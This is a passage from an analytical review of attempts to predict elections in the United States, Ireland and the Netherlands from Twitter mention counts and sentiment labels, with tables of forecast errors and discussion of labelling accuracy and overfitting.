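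In the later survey, he cited the gap in precision, 88.8% against 17.7%, as a reason not to expect errors to cancel. But unlike the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, precision depends heavily on how many people support each candidate, so a large gap is not enough to show that the errors are lopsided. Among these users, the classifier with even errors in the example above would have a precision of 94% for Obama and 27% for McCain.

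The accuracy and precision figures together imply that the word list assigned about 64% of Obama's voters to Obama (the hit rate), but also about 51% of McCain's (the false-alarm rate). Among 1,000 users like those who declared their vote, it would miss about 312 Obama voters and wrongly add about 68 McCain voters, so Obama's measured share would be 62% instead of 87%.

With these rates, the measured share could only range from 51%, if nobody supported Obama, to 64%, if everybody did. A 10-point change in real support would move the measured share by 1.3 points. The state forecasts fit this pattern fairly well. The table shows Obama's share of the vote in each state, followed by three estimates of it.

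| State | Result | Word list | Word list, weighted by age | Declared votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 62% | 63% | 63% | 92% |
| Florida | 51% | 66% | 64% | 81% |
| Indiana | 51% | 65% | 59% | 88% |
| Missouri | 50% | 68% | 67% | 84% |
| North Carolina | 50% | 67% | 68% | 98% |
| Ohio | 52% | 60% | 58% | 87% |
| Texas | 44% | 64% | 63% | 77% |
| MAE | – | 13.10 | 11.61 | 35.12 |

Obama's actual share was 18 points higher in California than in Texas, but the word list's forecast was slightly higher for Texas. All seven forecasts were between 60% and 68%. Some were above the theoretical limit of 64%, probably because the error rates come from a small group of users and may vary between states.

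The word list had an MAE of 13.10 points, compared with 15.87 for mention counts and 5.86 for the last-result baseline. Declared votes gave a far less accurate forecast than either Twitter method, even though they required no guessing about whom each user supported. Obama's supporters were heavily overrepresented among people who declared their vote, and the word list's errors moved its estimates closer to an even split. A more accurate labelling method might therefore have produced a worse forecast, although people who declared their vote may have favoured Obama more than other users did.

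### Weighting by age

Gayo-Avello also tried to correct for the age of Twitter users. Among the roughly 2,500 whose ages he found, 78% were between 18 and 44, compared with 47% of voters in 2008. Weighting these users to match turnout by age in the 2004 election reduced the MAE from 13.10 to 11.61 points. Using 2008 turnout, which a forecaster could not have known in advance, gave almost the same result (11.63).

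More than half of the total improvement came from Indiana, where the error fell from 14.2 to 8.6 points. In North Carolina, the error rose from 16.4 to 18.0 points. The weighted forecast covered only users of known age, while the original covered everyone. Gayo-Avello did not publish an unweighted forecast for the smaller group, so some of the difference may come from the change in users rather than the weighting.

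Age weighting changes how much each user counts but does not change the labels. If a program mistakes half of McCain's voters for Obama's in every age group, it will still do so after weighting. Weighting also cannot correct for differences within an age group, for instance if McCain's supporters posted less than Obama's supporters of the same age. Gayo-Avello thought this likely, but had too little data to tell whether Republicans used Twitter less or were reluctant to discuss their views there.

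### Six Senate races in 2010

Metaxas, Mustafaraj and Gayo-Avello (2011), in *How (Not) To Predict Elections*, describe the posts used for the six Senate races in which mention counts and a word list each picked three winners. For five of the races, they used a random sample of Twitter from 26 October to 1 November, the last week before the vote, which contained only 13,019 posts about those races. For the special election in Massachusetts, they collected nearly every post that named either candidate.

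| State | Error, mention counts | Correct winner? | Error, word list | Correct winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 6.3 | No | 1.1 | Yes |
| Colorado | 24.6 | No | 12.4 | Yes |
| Nevada | 1.9 | Yes | 4.7 | No |
| California | 3.8 | Yes | 6.3 | No |
| Kentucky | 39.6 | Yes | 1.2 | Yes |
| Delaware | 26.5 | No | 19.8 | No |
| Average | 17.1 | 3 of 6 | 7.6 | 3 of 6 |

The word list's average error was slightly lower than that of the last-result baseline, which Gayo-Avello put at 8.85 points for these races. But its errors ranged from about 1 point to nearly 20, and the method gave forecasters no way to tell which estimates to trust. Chung and Mustafaraj (2011) applied similar methods to another set of election posts in *Can Collective Sentiment Expressed on Twitter Predict Political Elections?* and also judged the methods inadequate.

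Massachusetts voted on 19 January, when the Republican Scott Brown beat the Democrat Martha Coakley. The collection ran from 13 to 20 January, so it included posts about the result, but the forecasts used only the six days before the vote. This made a large difference:

| Posts counted | Brown's mention share | Brown's share, word list |
|---|---|---|
| Six days before the vote | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| Election day | 50.1% | 55.8% |
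| Ten hours after the vote | 70.3% | 72.8% |
| All posts | 53.3% | 59.0% |
| Actual vote | 52.4% | 52.4% |

Counting every post would have made a wrong prediction look accurate to within a point, because news of Brown's victory prompted many more mentions. The same posts would have raised the word list's error from 1.1 to 6.6 points. Metaxas and colleagues argued that researchers should state their collection dates, keywords and formulas before an election, because adjustments tend to look obvious afterwards.

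### Hand labels in Massachusetts

Metaxas and colleagues also checked how well the word list labelled individual posts. They picked users who gave a location in Massachusetts and had only one post in the collection, then read all 2,259 of those posts.

| Hand label | Word list: positive | Word list: negative | Word list: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Brown | 216 | 45 | 254 |
| Opposes Brown | 124 | 76 | 150 |
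| Supports Coakley | 240 | 72 | 213 |
| Opposes Coakley | 70 | 67 | 105 |
| Neutral | 249 | 82 | 296 |

The word list agreed with the hand labels on 895 posts, or 39.6%. Metaxas and colleagues reported an accuracy of 36.85%, the average across the five rows. Both figures are only a little better than picking one of the three labels at random. The word list did especially badly on attacks, labelling 194 of them positive and only 143 negative.

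The word list came closer than the hand labels to Brown's actual share of the vote, which was 52.4%. The two-candidate formula, which treats an attack on one candidate as support for the other, gives Brown 46.4% with the hand labels. The word list gives him 52.6% if posts that the readers marked neutral are left out.

The formula for labelling errors explains how this happened. Among the posts that the word list classified as positive or negative, 43.7% favoured Brown according to the hand labels. The word list counted 71% of these for Brown, but it also counted 38% of the posts that favoured Coakley for him, partly because it classified 124 attacks on Brown as praise. Brown's measured share is therefore 0.437 × 0.71 + 0.563 × 0.38, or about 52.6%. The people posting favoured Coakley more than voters did, and the word list's errors happened to favour Brown by a similar amount.

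This is weak evidence that word lists are better than human readers, because it comes from one election and Metaxas and colleagues do not say whether they removed posts written after the vote from the hand-labelled sample. The word list also failed a test with 925 posts from an organised smear campaign against Coakley. It labelled 344 negative, 369 positive and 212 neutral, so under the two-candidate formula the campaign would have slightly increased her predicted support.

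In another test, Metaxas and colleagues estimated the politics of about 14,000 users from the members of Congress those users followed. They compared these estimates with the users' votes as predicted using the word list. Liberal users scored high on the first scale and supporters of Brown scored high on the second, so the correlation should have been strongly negative, but it was only −0.18. They concluded that hoping for errors to cancel out somehow was "not defensible".

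### Correcting the measured share

A forecaster who knows a program's error rates can work backwards from the measured share to the true one:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to labels from language models. When the true share is 60%, the classifier with even errors gives an estimate of 54%, which the correction changes to (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 60%. The classifier with lopsided errors gives an estimate of 71%, which the correction changes to (0.71 − 0.35) / 0.60, also 60%.

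The correction also magnifies random error in the measured share, by 2.5 times for the classifier with even errors and 1.7 times for the lopsided one. Although its raw estimate is worse, the lopsided classifier is therefore the better choice if the forecaster can correct it. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the correction becomes unstable when the hit rate and false-alarm rate are close together. For Gayo-Avello's word list, these rates differ by only 0.13. The correction would multiply its random errors nearly eightfold and put Obama's support among Florida users at an impossible 117%.

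To estimate the two rates, people have to label a sample of posts, and the rates must be the same in that sample as in the posts used for the forecast. During a campaign, a sample from a quiet week in August may give the wrong rates for the days after a debate, so the hand-labelled posts should come from the same collection window as the forecast. Trained classifiers have a related weakness. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) found that methods for estimating the shares of positive, neutral and negative posts were generally most accurate when those shares were close to the ones in the training data.

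Even a perfect correction for labelling errors would measure only the opinions in the posts, not those of the voters. In Massachusetts, such a correction would have moved Brown's share from about 53% to the 46% given by the hand labels, making the forecast wrong about the winner.

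## Ireland 2011: a classifier trained on hand labels, with several time samples

Ireland elected a new parliament on 25 February 2011, during an economic crisis. Fine Gael came first with 36.1% of the vote, followed by Labour (19.4%), Fianna Fáil (17.4%), Sinn Féin (9.9%) and the Greens (1.8%). Fianna Fáil had won 41.6% four years earlier and had governed in coalition with the Greens, who withdrew in January 2011.

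Bermingham and Smeaton used the 2011 Irish election to test which posts to count and whether adding sentiment improves the prediction. Counting every post from the last 18 days gave an error of 5.58 points, and counting only recent posts gave a larger one. The error of 3.67 points reported with sentiment added was measured against opinion polls rather than the election result, so it doesn't show that sentiment made the prediction more accurate.

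### The posts and the labels

The 32,578 posts, from 8 to 25 February, came from a live page on the news site TheJournal.ie that showed how often and how favourably Twitter users mentioned each party. *Researcher analyses election 'sentiment' twitter trends* (Kennedy, 2011) described the page two days before the vote, so the classifier was already running. The vote-share forecasts appeared only afterwards. Bermingham and Smeaton removed posts that reported poll results so that the polls would not affect the count.

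Nine people labelled posts in two sessions a week apart, both before 8 February. They judged each post's attitude to a particular party or candidate, and were told to treat a report of good or bad news as neutral unless the user expressed an opinion about it. They produced 7,203 usable labels: 884 positive, 2,537 negative, 3,629 neutral and 153 mixed.

The nine annotators' agreement of 0.478 was low, and inexperience may be part of the reason. Bermingham (2011) reports in *Sentiment Analysis and Real-time Microblog Search* that the nine were new to the task, while two experienced annotators reached 0.78 on posts about the television talent show *The X Factor*. But opinions about singers may also be easier to recognise than opinions about parties.

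A Naive Bayes classifier had so few positive examples to learn from that it found only 6 of the 884 positive posts. Bermingham and Smeaton improved it with boosting, which trains a classifier over several rounds and gives more weight to the kinds of post it missed in earlier rounds. The boosted version found 295 positive posts and labelled 65% of all posts correctly. The table shows its results from Bermingham's thesis, which reports slightly more negative labels than the paper.

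| Hand label | Classifier: positive | Classifier: negative | Classifier: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 295 | 243 | 346 |
| Negative | 59 | 1,872 | 785 |
| Neutral | 154 | 936 | 2,538 |

The annotators found about three negative posts for every positive one, but the classifier found six. The classifier also found a ratio of about six to one in the campaign posts, so the true ratio there may have been closer to three to one.

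The classifier's mistakes also pull each party's positive share towards its mention share. Of the 508 posts it called positive, 213 (42%) were negative or neutral, and a party that people mention often will get more of these. If a party had 20% of all posts but 40% of the truly positive ones, a classifier with these error rates would put its positive share at about 30%.

Other researchers found posts from this election just as hard to label. In *Sentiment Analysis of Political Tweets*, Bakliwal, Foster and colleagues (2013) used 2,624 posts from late January, labelled by two people who knew Irish politics. Their best classifier was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 59% for a word list tuned to the same posts and 54% for calling every post neutral. These figures exclude 344 posts that the annotators flagged as sarcastic, of which the word list got only a quarter right.

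### Recent posts did worse

Bermingham and Smeaton calculated each party's share of mentions, of positive posts and of negative posts for nine samples. Three samples covered the last day, three days and seven days, and four contained the most recent posts, in sizes from 1,000 to 10,000. The other two were the whole collection and the hand-labelled posts from before 8 February. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) against the election result, in percentage points.

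| Posts counted | Mention share | Positive share | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 5.58 | 5.76 | 6.58 |
| Last 7 days | 7.90 | 7.18 | 9.82 |
| Last 3 days | 9.20 | 8.05 | 12.03 |
| Last day | 8.41 | 5.74 | 12.48 |
| Last 10,000 posts | 9.26 | 8.08 | 12.06 |
| Last 5,000 posts | 7.23 | 7.01 | 10.66 |
| Last 2,000 posts | 7.95 | 6.63 | 13.35 |
| Last 1,000 posts | 8.05 | 8.57 | 10.88 |
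| Hand-labelled posts | 9.68 | 10.37 | 11.28 |

For mention share, every recent sample was less accurate than the full 18 days, and the error for the last three days was 65% larger. Shorter windows had also done worse in the German recalculation. For positive share, the last day alone did as well as all 18 days, but the last three days and the last seven both did worse, so the one-day result may be luck.

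Bermingham and Smeaton thought the whole period did best because it contained more posts. They noted that its error against successive polls fell as posts accumulated, while the error for the latest 1,000 posts did not. But sample size is unlikely to explain errors this large in mention share. If a party has 20% of all mentions, a random sample of 1,000 posts will usually put it between 17.5% and 22.5%. The latest 10,000 posts also did worse than the latest 1,000.

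A likelier explanation is that the whole period covers more days, so a single news story has less effect on the total. Drawing 1,000 posts at random from all 18 days would test this. If the prediction error for this sample stayed near 5.6 points, that would mean the spread of days matters more than the number of posts.

Sample size matters more for positive share because the classifier rated only about 7% of the labelled posts positive. A sample of 1,000 posts would therefore contain roughly 70 positive ones across five parties, and a party with a true share of 20% could come out at 11% or 29%. Bermingham and Smeaton saw the positive share for the latest 1,000 posts swing widely from poll to poll.

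The hand-labelled posts had the largest error for both mention share and positive share, although their labels were the most accurate. Bermingham and Smeaton suggested that the posts were too old. The labels can't be the main cause, because mention share doesn't use them and still missed by 9.68 points. Positive share calculated from the hand labels missed by 10.37 points, so even with the most accurate labels it predicted the vote less well than mention share.

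All these errors seem to be calculated with the five parties' shares rescaled to total 100%, although others won 15.4% of the vote. The exit poll's published error of 1.08 points can be reproduced from the official result only with that rescaling. Gayo-Avello put the error of the last-result baseline at 6.26 points, but it is about 11.4 points for these five parties after the same rescaling, because Fianna Fáil's vote had collapsed.

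### Adding sentiment to the count

Positive and negative shares compare the parties with one another. Bermingham and Smeaton also wanted a measure of how people felt about each party on its own, so they used the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative posts:

sentiment score of A = log₁₀((favourable posts about A + 1) / (unfavourable posts about A + 1))

The score is 0 when a party has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable posts, and −1 when it has about ten unfavourable posts for each favourable one. Adding 1 to each count avoids dividing by zero. A party with 9 favourable and 59 unfavourable posts scores log₁₀(10/60), or −0.78.

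They then combined the four measures in a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. They chose the weights that best reproduced the parties' shares in opinion polls published during the campaign. For the whole period, the formula was:

predicted share = 1.34 × mention share + 0.65 × positive share − 1.00 × negative share + 0.22 × sentiment score + 0.18

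Here the shares are fractions, so 20% is 0.20. A party with 20% of each kind of post and a sentiment score of −0.75 gets a prediction of about 21%. If its positive share were 25%, with everything else the same, the prediction would rise by 3.3 percentage points.

To see which measures mattered, they fitted separate regressions with different combinations. These are the errors against the polls:

| Measures used | Whole period | Last 1,000 posts |
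|---|---|---|
| Mention share | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Mention share and sentiment score | 4.03 | 5.47 |
| Positive and negative shares | 4.00 | 5.94 |
| Mention, positive and negative shares | 3.83 | 4.86 |
| All four | 3.67 | 4.86 |

### Why 3.67 points is not a forecast from Twitter

In the comparison of published results by Gayo-Avello, the error for this election falls from 5.58 points with mention counts to 3.67 with sentiment, and both figures appear as errors against the result. In the original paper, only the first one is. The second is the error of the regression against the polls that set its weights. With the two tests separated, the improvement disappears:

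| Forecast | Error against the polls | Error against the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mention share, whole period | 5.51 | 5.58 |
| Regression with sentiment, whole period | 3.67 | 5.85 |
| Mention share, last 1,000 posts | 5.73 | 8.05 |
| Regression with sentiment, last 1,000 posts | 4.86 | 8.04 |
| Nine campaign polls, on average | – | 1.61 |
| Exit poll | – | 1.08 |

For the whole period, adding sentiment made the forecast of the election slightly worse. For the last 1,000 posts it made no difference.

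The lower error against the polls is weak evidence for sentiment, because adding any measure to an ordinary linear regression, even random numbers, nearly always lowers the squared error on the data used for fitting and cannot raise it. Nine polls of five parties give at most 45 figures to fit, and the polls changed little from one to the next. Bermingham and Smeaton could have fitted the weights to the early polls and tested them on the later ones. They acknowledged that the regression was overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training data too closely to predict other data as well.

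The polls' own errors explain only part of the gap between 3.67 and 5.85. The polls missed the result by 1.61 points on average, so a forecast that missed it by 5.85 points must have been at least 4.2 points from a typical poll. The formula therefore seems to have matched the polls less well at the end than during the campaign.

Even if the formula had kept its accuracy, it would still have needed the polls, which determined the weight and sign of each Twitter measure. Without them, a forecaster would not have known to multiply mention share by 1.34 or to subtract negative share. A forecaster who had the polls could have come much closer to the result by averaging them.

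### Volume, sentiment and the critics

Bermingham and Smeaton concluded that Twitter had some predictive value, but that their error was too large to compete with polls. The number of posts was the strongest single measure, and sentiment improved on it only marginally. They suggested that sentiment was weaker because it often reflects a passing reaction to the news, while the number of posts may reflect a party's popularity.

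They thought the sentiment score added little once the formula included the positive and negative shares, and cited its tiny weight of −0.0075 as evidence. But their results list that weight for the last 1,000 posts. For the whole period, which they were discussing, the weight was 0.22, enough to move a prediction by several points. The errors are better evidence for their conclusion, since adding the score to the other three measures lowered the error against the polls only from 3.83 to 3.67.

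The forecasts were furthest off for the Greens, whose support they overstated, and Fianna Fáil, whose support they understated. Bermingham and Smeaton suspected that Green supporters were unusually active online and that Fianna Fáil kept some loyal voters despite the hostile posts. The regression could not correct for either problem, because it used the same weights for every party. Many people also mentioned the Greens to remark on how little support they had, and the forecast counted these mentions in the party's favour, as happened with Germany's FDP in 2013.

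Sentiment looked more useful in the last few days. The parties' scores were close together for most of the campaign but began to separate shortly before the vote, when Labour and Sinn Féin moved towards positive scores. Both then won a record number of seats. Each score was an average of the previous three days, so posts written after the vote could not have caused the earlier change. Bermingham and Smeaton wondered whether users became more thoughtful as the vote approached. Users may also have been reacting to the final polls, in which case the change contained little new information.

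Gayo-Avello objected that there is little point in training a forecast on polls if it is less accurate than the polls, so he treated its apparent success as inconclusive. Such a method could still be useful if weights learned from polls in one election worked in another, or in places without polls, but Bermingham and Smeaton did not test this. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017), a review of the wider research, also found mixed results when forecasters added sentiment to counts.

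A later attempt to predict an Irish election was less accurate, though it used far fewer posts. Tsintzou (2016), in *Election Analysis and Prediction of Election Results with Twitter*, collected a random sample of posts around the vote of 26 February 2016 and found about 1,500 mentions of the four largest parties or their leaders. Labour had 27% of the mentions but 9% of the four-party vote, while Fianna Fáil had 13% of the mentions and 35% of the vote. The MAE works out at 12.9 points for mention share and 15.3 for a forecast based on each party's ratio of positive to negative posts. The collection ran until 1 March, so some posts may have been reactions to the result.

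## The Netherlands 2011 to 2019: one method over five elections, and 17,000 hand-labelled posts

The studies of Germany, the United States and Ireland mostly covered one election each, so a good result could have come from settings that happened to suit that election. Dutch researchers collected posts continuously from December 2010 and counted party names the same way for five national votes. The 2012 and 2017 votes were for the lower house of parliament, and the other three, in 2011, 2015 and 2019, were for the provincial assemblies, whose members then choose the senate. Eleven parties won seats in all five votes.

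The researchers also had people label 17,000 posts by hand, to measure how much a forecast improves when it doesn't rely on a program to label each post. The forecast improved slightly, but the labels that made it more accurate in one election made it less accurate in another.

### The 2011 senate election

On 2 March 2011, Dutch voters elected the 566 provincial representatives who would choose the 75 senators in May. Tjong Kim Sang and Bos (2012), in *Predicting the 2011 Dutch Senate Election Results with Twitter*, tried to predict each party's senate seats. They started with a trial on posts from one day, 16 February, about 7,000 of which named a party. They converted each party's post count into seats and compared the results with the average of two polls from the same week. The differences added up to 21 seats. The largest was for the PVV, an anti-Islam party, which had enough posts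 for 18 seats but was polling at 12.

They then added corrections one after another. The table also compares each version with the election result two weeks later.

| Forecast from the posts of 16 February | Seats away from the polls | Seats away from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 21 | 20 |
| One post per user, and only posts naming one party | 25 | 24 |
| The same, weighted by sentiment | 23 | 22 |
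| The same, also weighted to match the polls | 2 | 8 |

To calculate the sentiment weights, both researchers labelled the same 1,678 posts as negative or not negative towards the party named, and agreed on 1,333 (kappa 0.59). They then multiplied each party's post count by the proportion of its posts that were not negative. This proportion was 0.49 for the PVV, whose predicted seats fell from 19 to 13. The green party GroenLinks, at 0.81, rose from 7 predicted seats to 9, while polls put it at 4.

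The last correction was meant to account for the difference between Twitter users and voters. Tjong Kim Sang and Bos did not know the users' ages, so they weighted each party's count to match the polls. Labour, which had too few posts, got a weight of 1.76.

For the real forecast, they applied the same weights to the 64,395 posts from the last week before the vote. They chose a week because they thought a day would give too few posts and a month would reach back to before people were discussing the election. The forecast was off by 18 seats in total, compared with 14 for each of two final polls. Its MAE in vote shares was 1.45 points.

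The sentiment weights had no effect on this forecast, because the correction to the polls cancels them out:

poll weight = poll share / (sentiment weight × mention share on 16 February)

forecast = mention share in the last week × sentiment weight × poll weight

Putting the first line into the second gives

forecast = poll share × (mention share in the last week / mention share on 16 February)

apart from rescaling so that the parties add up to 100%. The forecast was therefore the mid-February polls, adjusted for how each party's mention share had changed since then.

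Tjong Kim Sang and Bos tested what the posts contributed by repeating the calculation as if every party always had the same number of posts. This forecast relied only on the mid-February polls and was off by 8 seats. Using the real post counts raised the error to 18 seats and improved the forecast only for the PVV. For D66, a liberal party, the real counts raised the forecast from 5 seats to 8, but the party won 5.

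The evidence that plain counts beat the version corrected with sentiment and polls is doubtful. Gayo-Avello later converted the seat errors into an MAE of 0.89 points for plain counts, 1.33 for counts limited to one post per user, and 2.0 for the corrected version. But 0.89 points is exactly equivalent to an error of 8 seats (8 / 12 parties / 75 seats), which was the error of the calculation that ignored the posts. Tjong Kim Sang and Bos published no plain count for the last week. Their plain count for 16 February works out at an MAE of 2.2 points, slightly worse than the final forecast and slightly better than the last-result baseline, which Gayo-Avello put at 2.38.

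Three years later, Tjong Kim Sang concluded in *Twitter als bron voor het peilen van meningen* (2015) that posts do not seem to help predict elections. The slides for this talk show that 34% of Dutch Twitter users were aged 10 to 19, compared with 12% of the population, and fewer than 2% were 60 or older, compared with 22%. They also show that too few posts had a location to make separate forecasts for the provinces. In one four-week period before an election, 233,205 posts named a party, but only 1,560 of those had a location.

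### Five days or ten in 2012

Twitter data gave a more hopeful result for the parliamentary election of 12 September 2012. In *Relating Political Party Mentions on Twitter with Polls and Election Results*, Sanders and van den Bosch counted party names in nearly 170,000 posts from the ten days before the election and election day, without correcting for sentiment or repeated posts.

| Forecast for 2012 | MAE |
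|---|---|
| Posts from election day | 2.4 |
| Posts from the day before | 2.4 |
| Posts from the last ten days before the vote | 2.2 |
| Posts from the last five days before the vote | 1.9 |
| Polls published the day before | 1.1 |

The five-day window gave a more accurate forecast than the ten-day one, whereas in Germany and Ireland shortening the window had usually made the forecast worse. The improvement came from Labour, which was gaining support during those ten days, and the Socialist Party, which was losing it, after their leaders' contrasting performances in the debates. Leaving out the first five days moved Labour's share of mentions from 20.2% to 22.2%, closer to its 25.1% of the vote, and the Socialists' from 12.0% to 10.3%, closer to their 9.8%. The shorter window was slightly less accurate for the other nine parties combined.

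A short window therefore helps when voters change their minds late, because it leaves out posts from before the change. But it also gives more weight to any single news story. Mentions of the PVV, for example, jumped five days before the vote, on the day of reports that the party had falsely declared money from the European Union. Which effect is larger depends on the campaign.

GroenLinks was overrepresented in all four windows, with between 7.0% and 8.9% of the mentions but 2.4% of the vote. The party was known for campaigning heavily on social media. The VVD, the conservative liberal party that won the election, was underrepresented in the five-day and ten-day windows, with about 21% of the mentions but 26.8% of the vote.

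Sanders and van den Bosch considered the counts a good complement to polls and rejected Gayo-Avello's view that Twitter could not predict elections. They proposed looking for the best window across several elections.

### The same settings for every election

By 2019 the two researchers had posts from all five elections and could test combinations of four settings. In three of the elections, the best combination had an error less than twice that of the polls. That is a lenient standard. If the polls were off by 1.1 points, a Twitter forecast could be off by nearly 2.2 and still meet it. The researchers could also identify the best combination for each election only after the results were known. When they used one combination for all five elections, the forecasts were less accurate.

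Using one combination for all five elections is closer to real forecasting, but the test still favours the method because the researchers chose that combination knowing all five results. A stricter test would be to choose the settings using only the elections from 2011 to 2017, then apply them unchanged to 2019.

Sanders and van den Bosch (2022) recall in *Correlating Political Party Names in Tweets, Newspapers and Election Results* that leaving out retweets, which are copies of other people's posts, made no substantial difference. That counts against the idea that a few widely shared messages caused most of the error.

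In another study, the researchers tried to correct for Twitter users' age and sex in two of the elections. They used a program to estimate both for each user, then adjusted the party counts to match the age and sex of the people who voted. This improved the forecast only slightly, and only in the election where the correlation between forecast and result had been 0.86. The correlation in the other election was already 0.97, which left less room for improvement. The program's age estimates were fairly inaccurate, so better ones might help more.

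In *Vox populi. On Forecasting Elections with Twitter*, a doctoral thesis on the whole project, Sanders (2023) concludes that reasonable predictions seem possible for individual elections, but that no single model could match traditional polls across all five elections.

### Labelling the posts by hand

Readers may object that all these forecasts counted praise and insults alike. In *Optimising Twitter-based Political Election Prediction with Relevance and Sentiment Filters*, Sanders and van den Bosch (2020) tested this objection with posts from the elections of 2011, 2012 and 2015. They recruited more than 500 people through their university to label a random selection, with at least three people reading each post. The ten-day collection window included election day, so some posts may have been reactions to the first results.

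| | 2011 | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts naming a party | 149,800 | 287,127 | 268,526 |
| MAE, all posts | 2.71 | 2.02 | 2.89 |
| Posts labelled by hand | 5,375 | 6,663 | 5,031 |
| MAE, labelled posts before any filtering | 2.65 | 1.99 | 2.57 |

For 2015, a last-result baseline that repeats the published vote shares from the 2011 provincial election has an MAE of 2.12 points, which is better than the count of 268,526 posts. The plain count was also worse than the baseline in 2011, when the baseline's error was 2.38 points, although Gayo-Avello worked from seats and not vote shares. In 2012 the count beat the baseline. Repeating the 2011 provincial result would have missed by 2.6 points, though the 2012 election was of a different kind.

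The annotators ticked any features that applied from a list of ten, so they could mark a post as both positive and negative rather than having to choose positive, negative or neutral.

| Feature | Ticked if the post ... | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Positive voting advice | recommends voting for a party | 0.46 |
| Positive voting endorsement | states that the user will vote or has voted for a party | 0.45 |
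| Not political | is not about politics, or is not in Dutch | 0.44 |
| Negative | is clearly negative | 0.40 |
| Positive | is clearly positive | 0.32 |
| Negative voting advice | recommends not voting for a party | 0.31 |
| Negative voting endorsement | states that the user will not vote or did not vote for a party | 0.29 |
| Sarcastic | is clearly ironic, sarcastic or cynical | 0.28 |
| Subjective | clearly shows the user's opinion | 0.20 |
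| Substantiated | supports a statement with some kind of argument | 0.15 |

The average kappa was 0.34. Tjong Kim Sang and Bos, two researchers answering a single yes-or-no question, had reached 0.59. Some people ticked features much more often than others. Kappa was only 0.44 even on whether a post was about politics.

Part of the reason is that many features were rare. For example, annotators marked about 5% of the posts as not political. If two people each tick 5% of posts and agree on 95% of them, chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Despite the 95% agreement, each person ticks only half of the posts that the other ticks.

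To reduce the effect of individual judgement, Sanders and van den Bosch assigned a feature to a post only if a majority of its labellers had ticked it. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A majority vote can't correct mistakes that people tend to share, such as taking a dry joke literally.

### The most criticised parties won more votes

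For each election, the researchers then calculated what percentage of each party's posts were positive and what percentage were negative, and compared both with the party's vote. Across all the parties and elections, the positive percentage had almost no correlation with the vote (0.07). The negative percentage had a correlation of 0.51, so parties with a higher percentage of negative posts tended to win more votes.

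Sanders and van den Bosch called this puzzling. A plausible explanation is that large parties, especially those in government, make decisions that many people dislike, while small parties are mentioned mainly by their supporters. In 2015, 47.5% of the posts about the VVD were negative and 12.0% were positive, yet it won the most votes, 16.7%. The Party for the Animals had the highest proportion of positive posts that year, 28.1%, and won 3.6% of the vote.

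These percentages describe the tone of each party's posts, but a forecast also depends on how many posts each party has. The researchers therefore filtered the posts by label, counted each party's remaining posts and recalculated the error.

| Posts counted | MAE 2011 | MAE 2012 | MAE 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled posts | 2.65 | 1.99 | 2.57 |
| Only positive | 3.36 | 2.87 | 2.48 |
| Only negative | 4.25 | 1.68 | 4.82 |
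| All except negative | 2.60 | 2.43 | 2.03 |
| All except sarcastic | 2.50 | 2.08 | 2.36 |
| Only positive voting endorsements | 3.93 | 3.16 | 1.90 |
| Only posts naming several parties | 1.99 | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Only posts naming one party | 3.23 | 2.28 | 2.54 |

Two thirds of the filters based on a single feature made the forecast worse. Counting only positive posts, which gives each party's positive share, raised the error by 0.7 points in 2011 and 0.9 in 2012, but lowered it by 0.1 in 2015.

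Positive voting endorsements are the closest thing on Twitter to a poll answer, since the user states a vote. In 2011 and 2012, counting only these posts gave a much larger error than counting all posts. The small number of endorsements explains some of the error. The 617 endorsements in 2011 gave an MAE of 3.9 points, though, while a random sample of 617 voters would typically give about 0.9. The people who announced their vote were evidently not typical of voters, as in the United States in 2008, where declared votes gave the least accurate forecast.

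In 2011 and 2012, posts naming several parties unexpectedly gave a better forecast than posts naming one party. Researchers often drop posts that name several parties because it is unclear which party the user supports.

### Why removing criticism made the 2012 forecast worse

The strangest result is for 2012, when leaving out negative posts increased the error and counting only negative posts reduced it. Sanders and van den Bosch called this unexpected and did not explain it, but their published figures suggest a reason.

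A filter changes a party's share only if it removes a larger or smaller proportion of that party's posts than of everyone's:

new share = old share × (proportion of the party's posts kept / proportion of all posts kept)

Removing the same percentage of every party's posts leaves the forecast unchanged. In 2012, however, 31.5% of posts about the VVD and 30.9% of posts about Labour were negative, compared with 19.8% for GroenLinks. Mention counts already underestimated the VVD and Labour and overestimated GroenLinks, so removing the negative posts moved all three forecasts further from the results. The next table shows the estimated effect, calculated by applying the percentages of negative posts to the ten-day mention shares from the earlier study of 2012.

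| Party | Vote | All posts | Without negative posts | Negative posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VVD | 26.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| Labour | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.0% | 23.6% |
| GroenLinks | 2.4% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 6.4% |

Across all eleven parties, this estimate has an MAE of 2.2 points with all posts, 2.8 without the negative posts and 1.7 with only the negative posts. The researchers' own figures, from the labelled sample, are 1.99, 2.43 and 1.68, which gives the same ranking.

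Removing criticism therefore helps when the most criticised parties have too many mentions and hurts when they have too few. In 2015 it lowered the error by about half a point, presumably because the most criticised parties had too many mentions that year. As in Germany, a forecaster would need polls to know beforehand which case applies.

### Searching for the best filter

Sanders and van den Bosch also had a computer try every possible filter based on the ten features and whether a post named several parties. For each of these eleven features, a filter could ignore it, exclude posts that had it, require it, or accept it as one of several alternatives, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. To avoid relying on a handful of posts, they considered only filters that left at least 2,500 posts in each election.

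| Election | Best MAE | Gain | Posts left | What the best filter did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.26 | 0.39 | 2,527 | Dropped negative, sarcastic and substantiated posts, all voting endorsements, and negative voting advice |
| 2012 | 1.49 | 0.50 | 2,529 | Kept posts that were positive, negative or substantiated, but dropped positive endorsements and positive advice |
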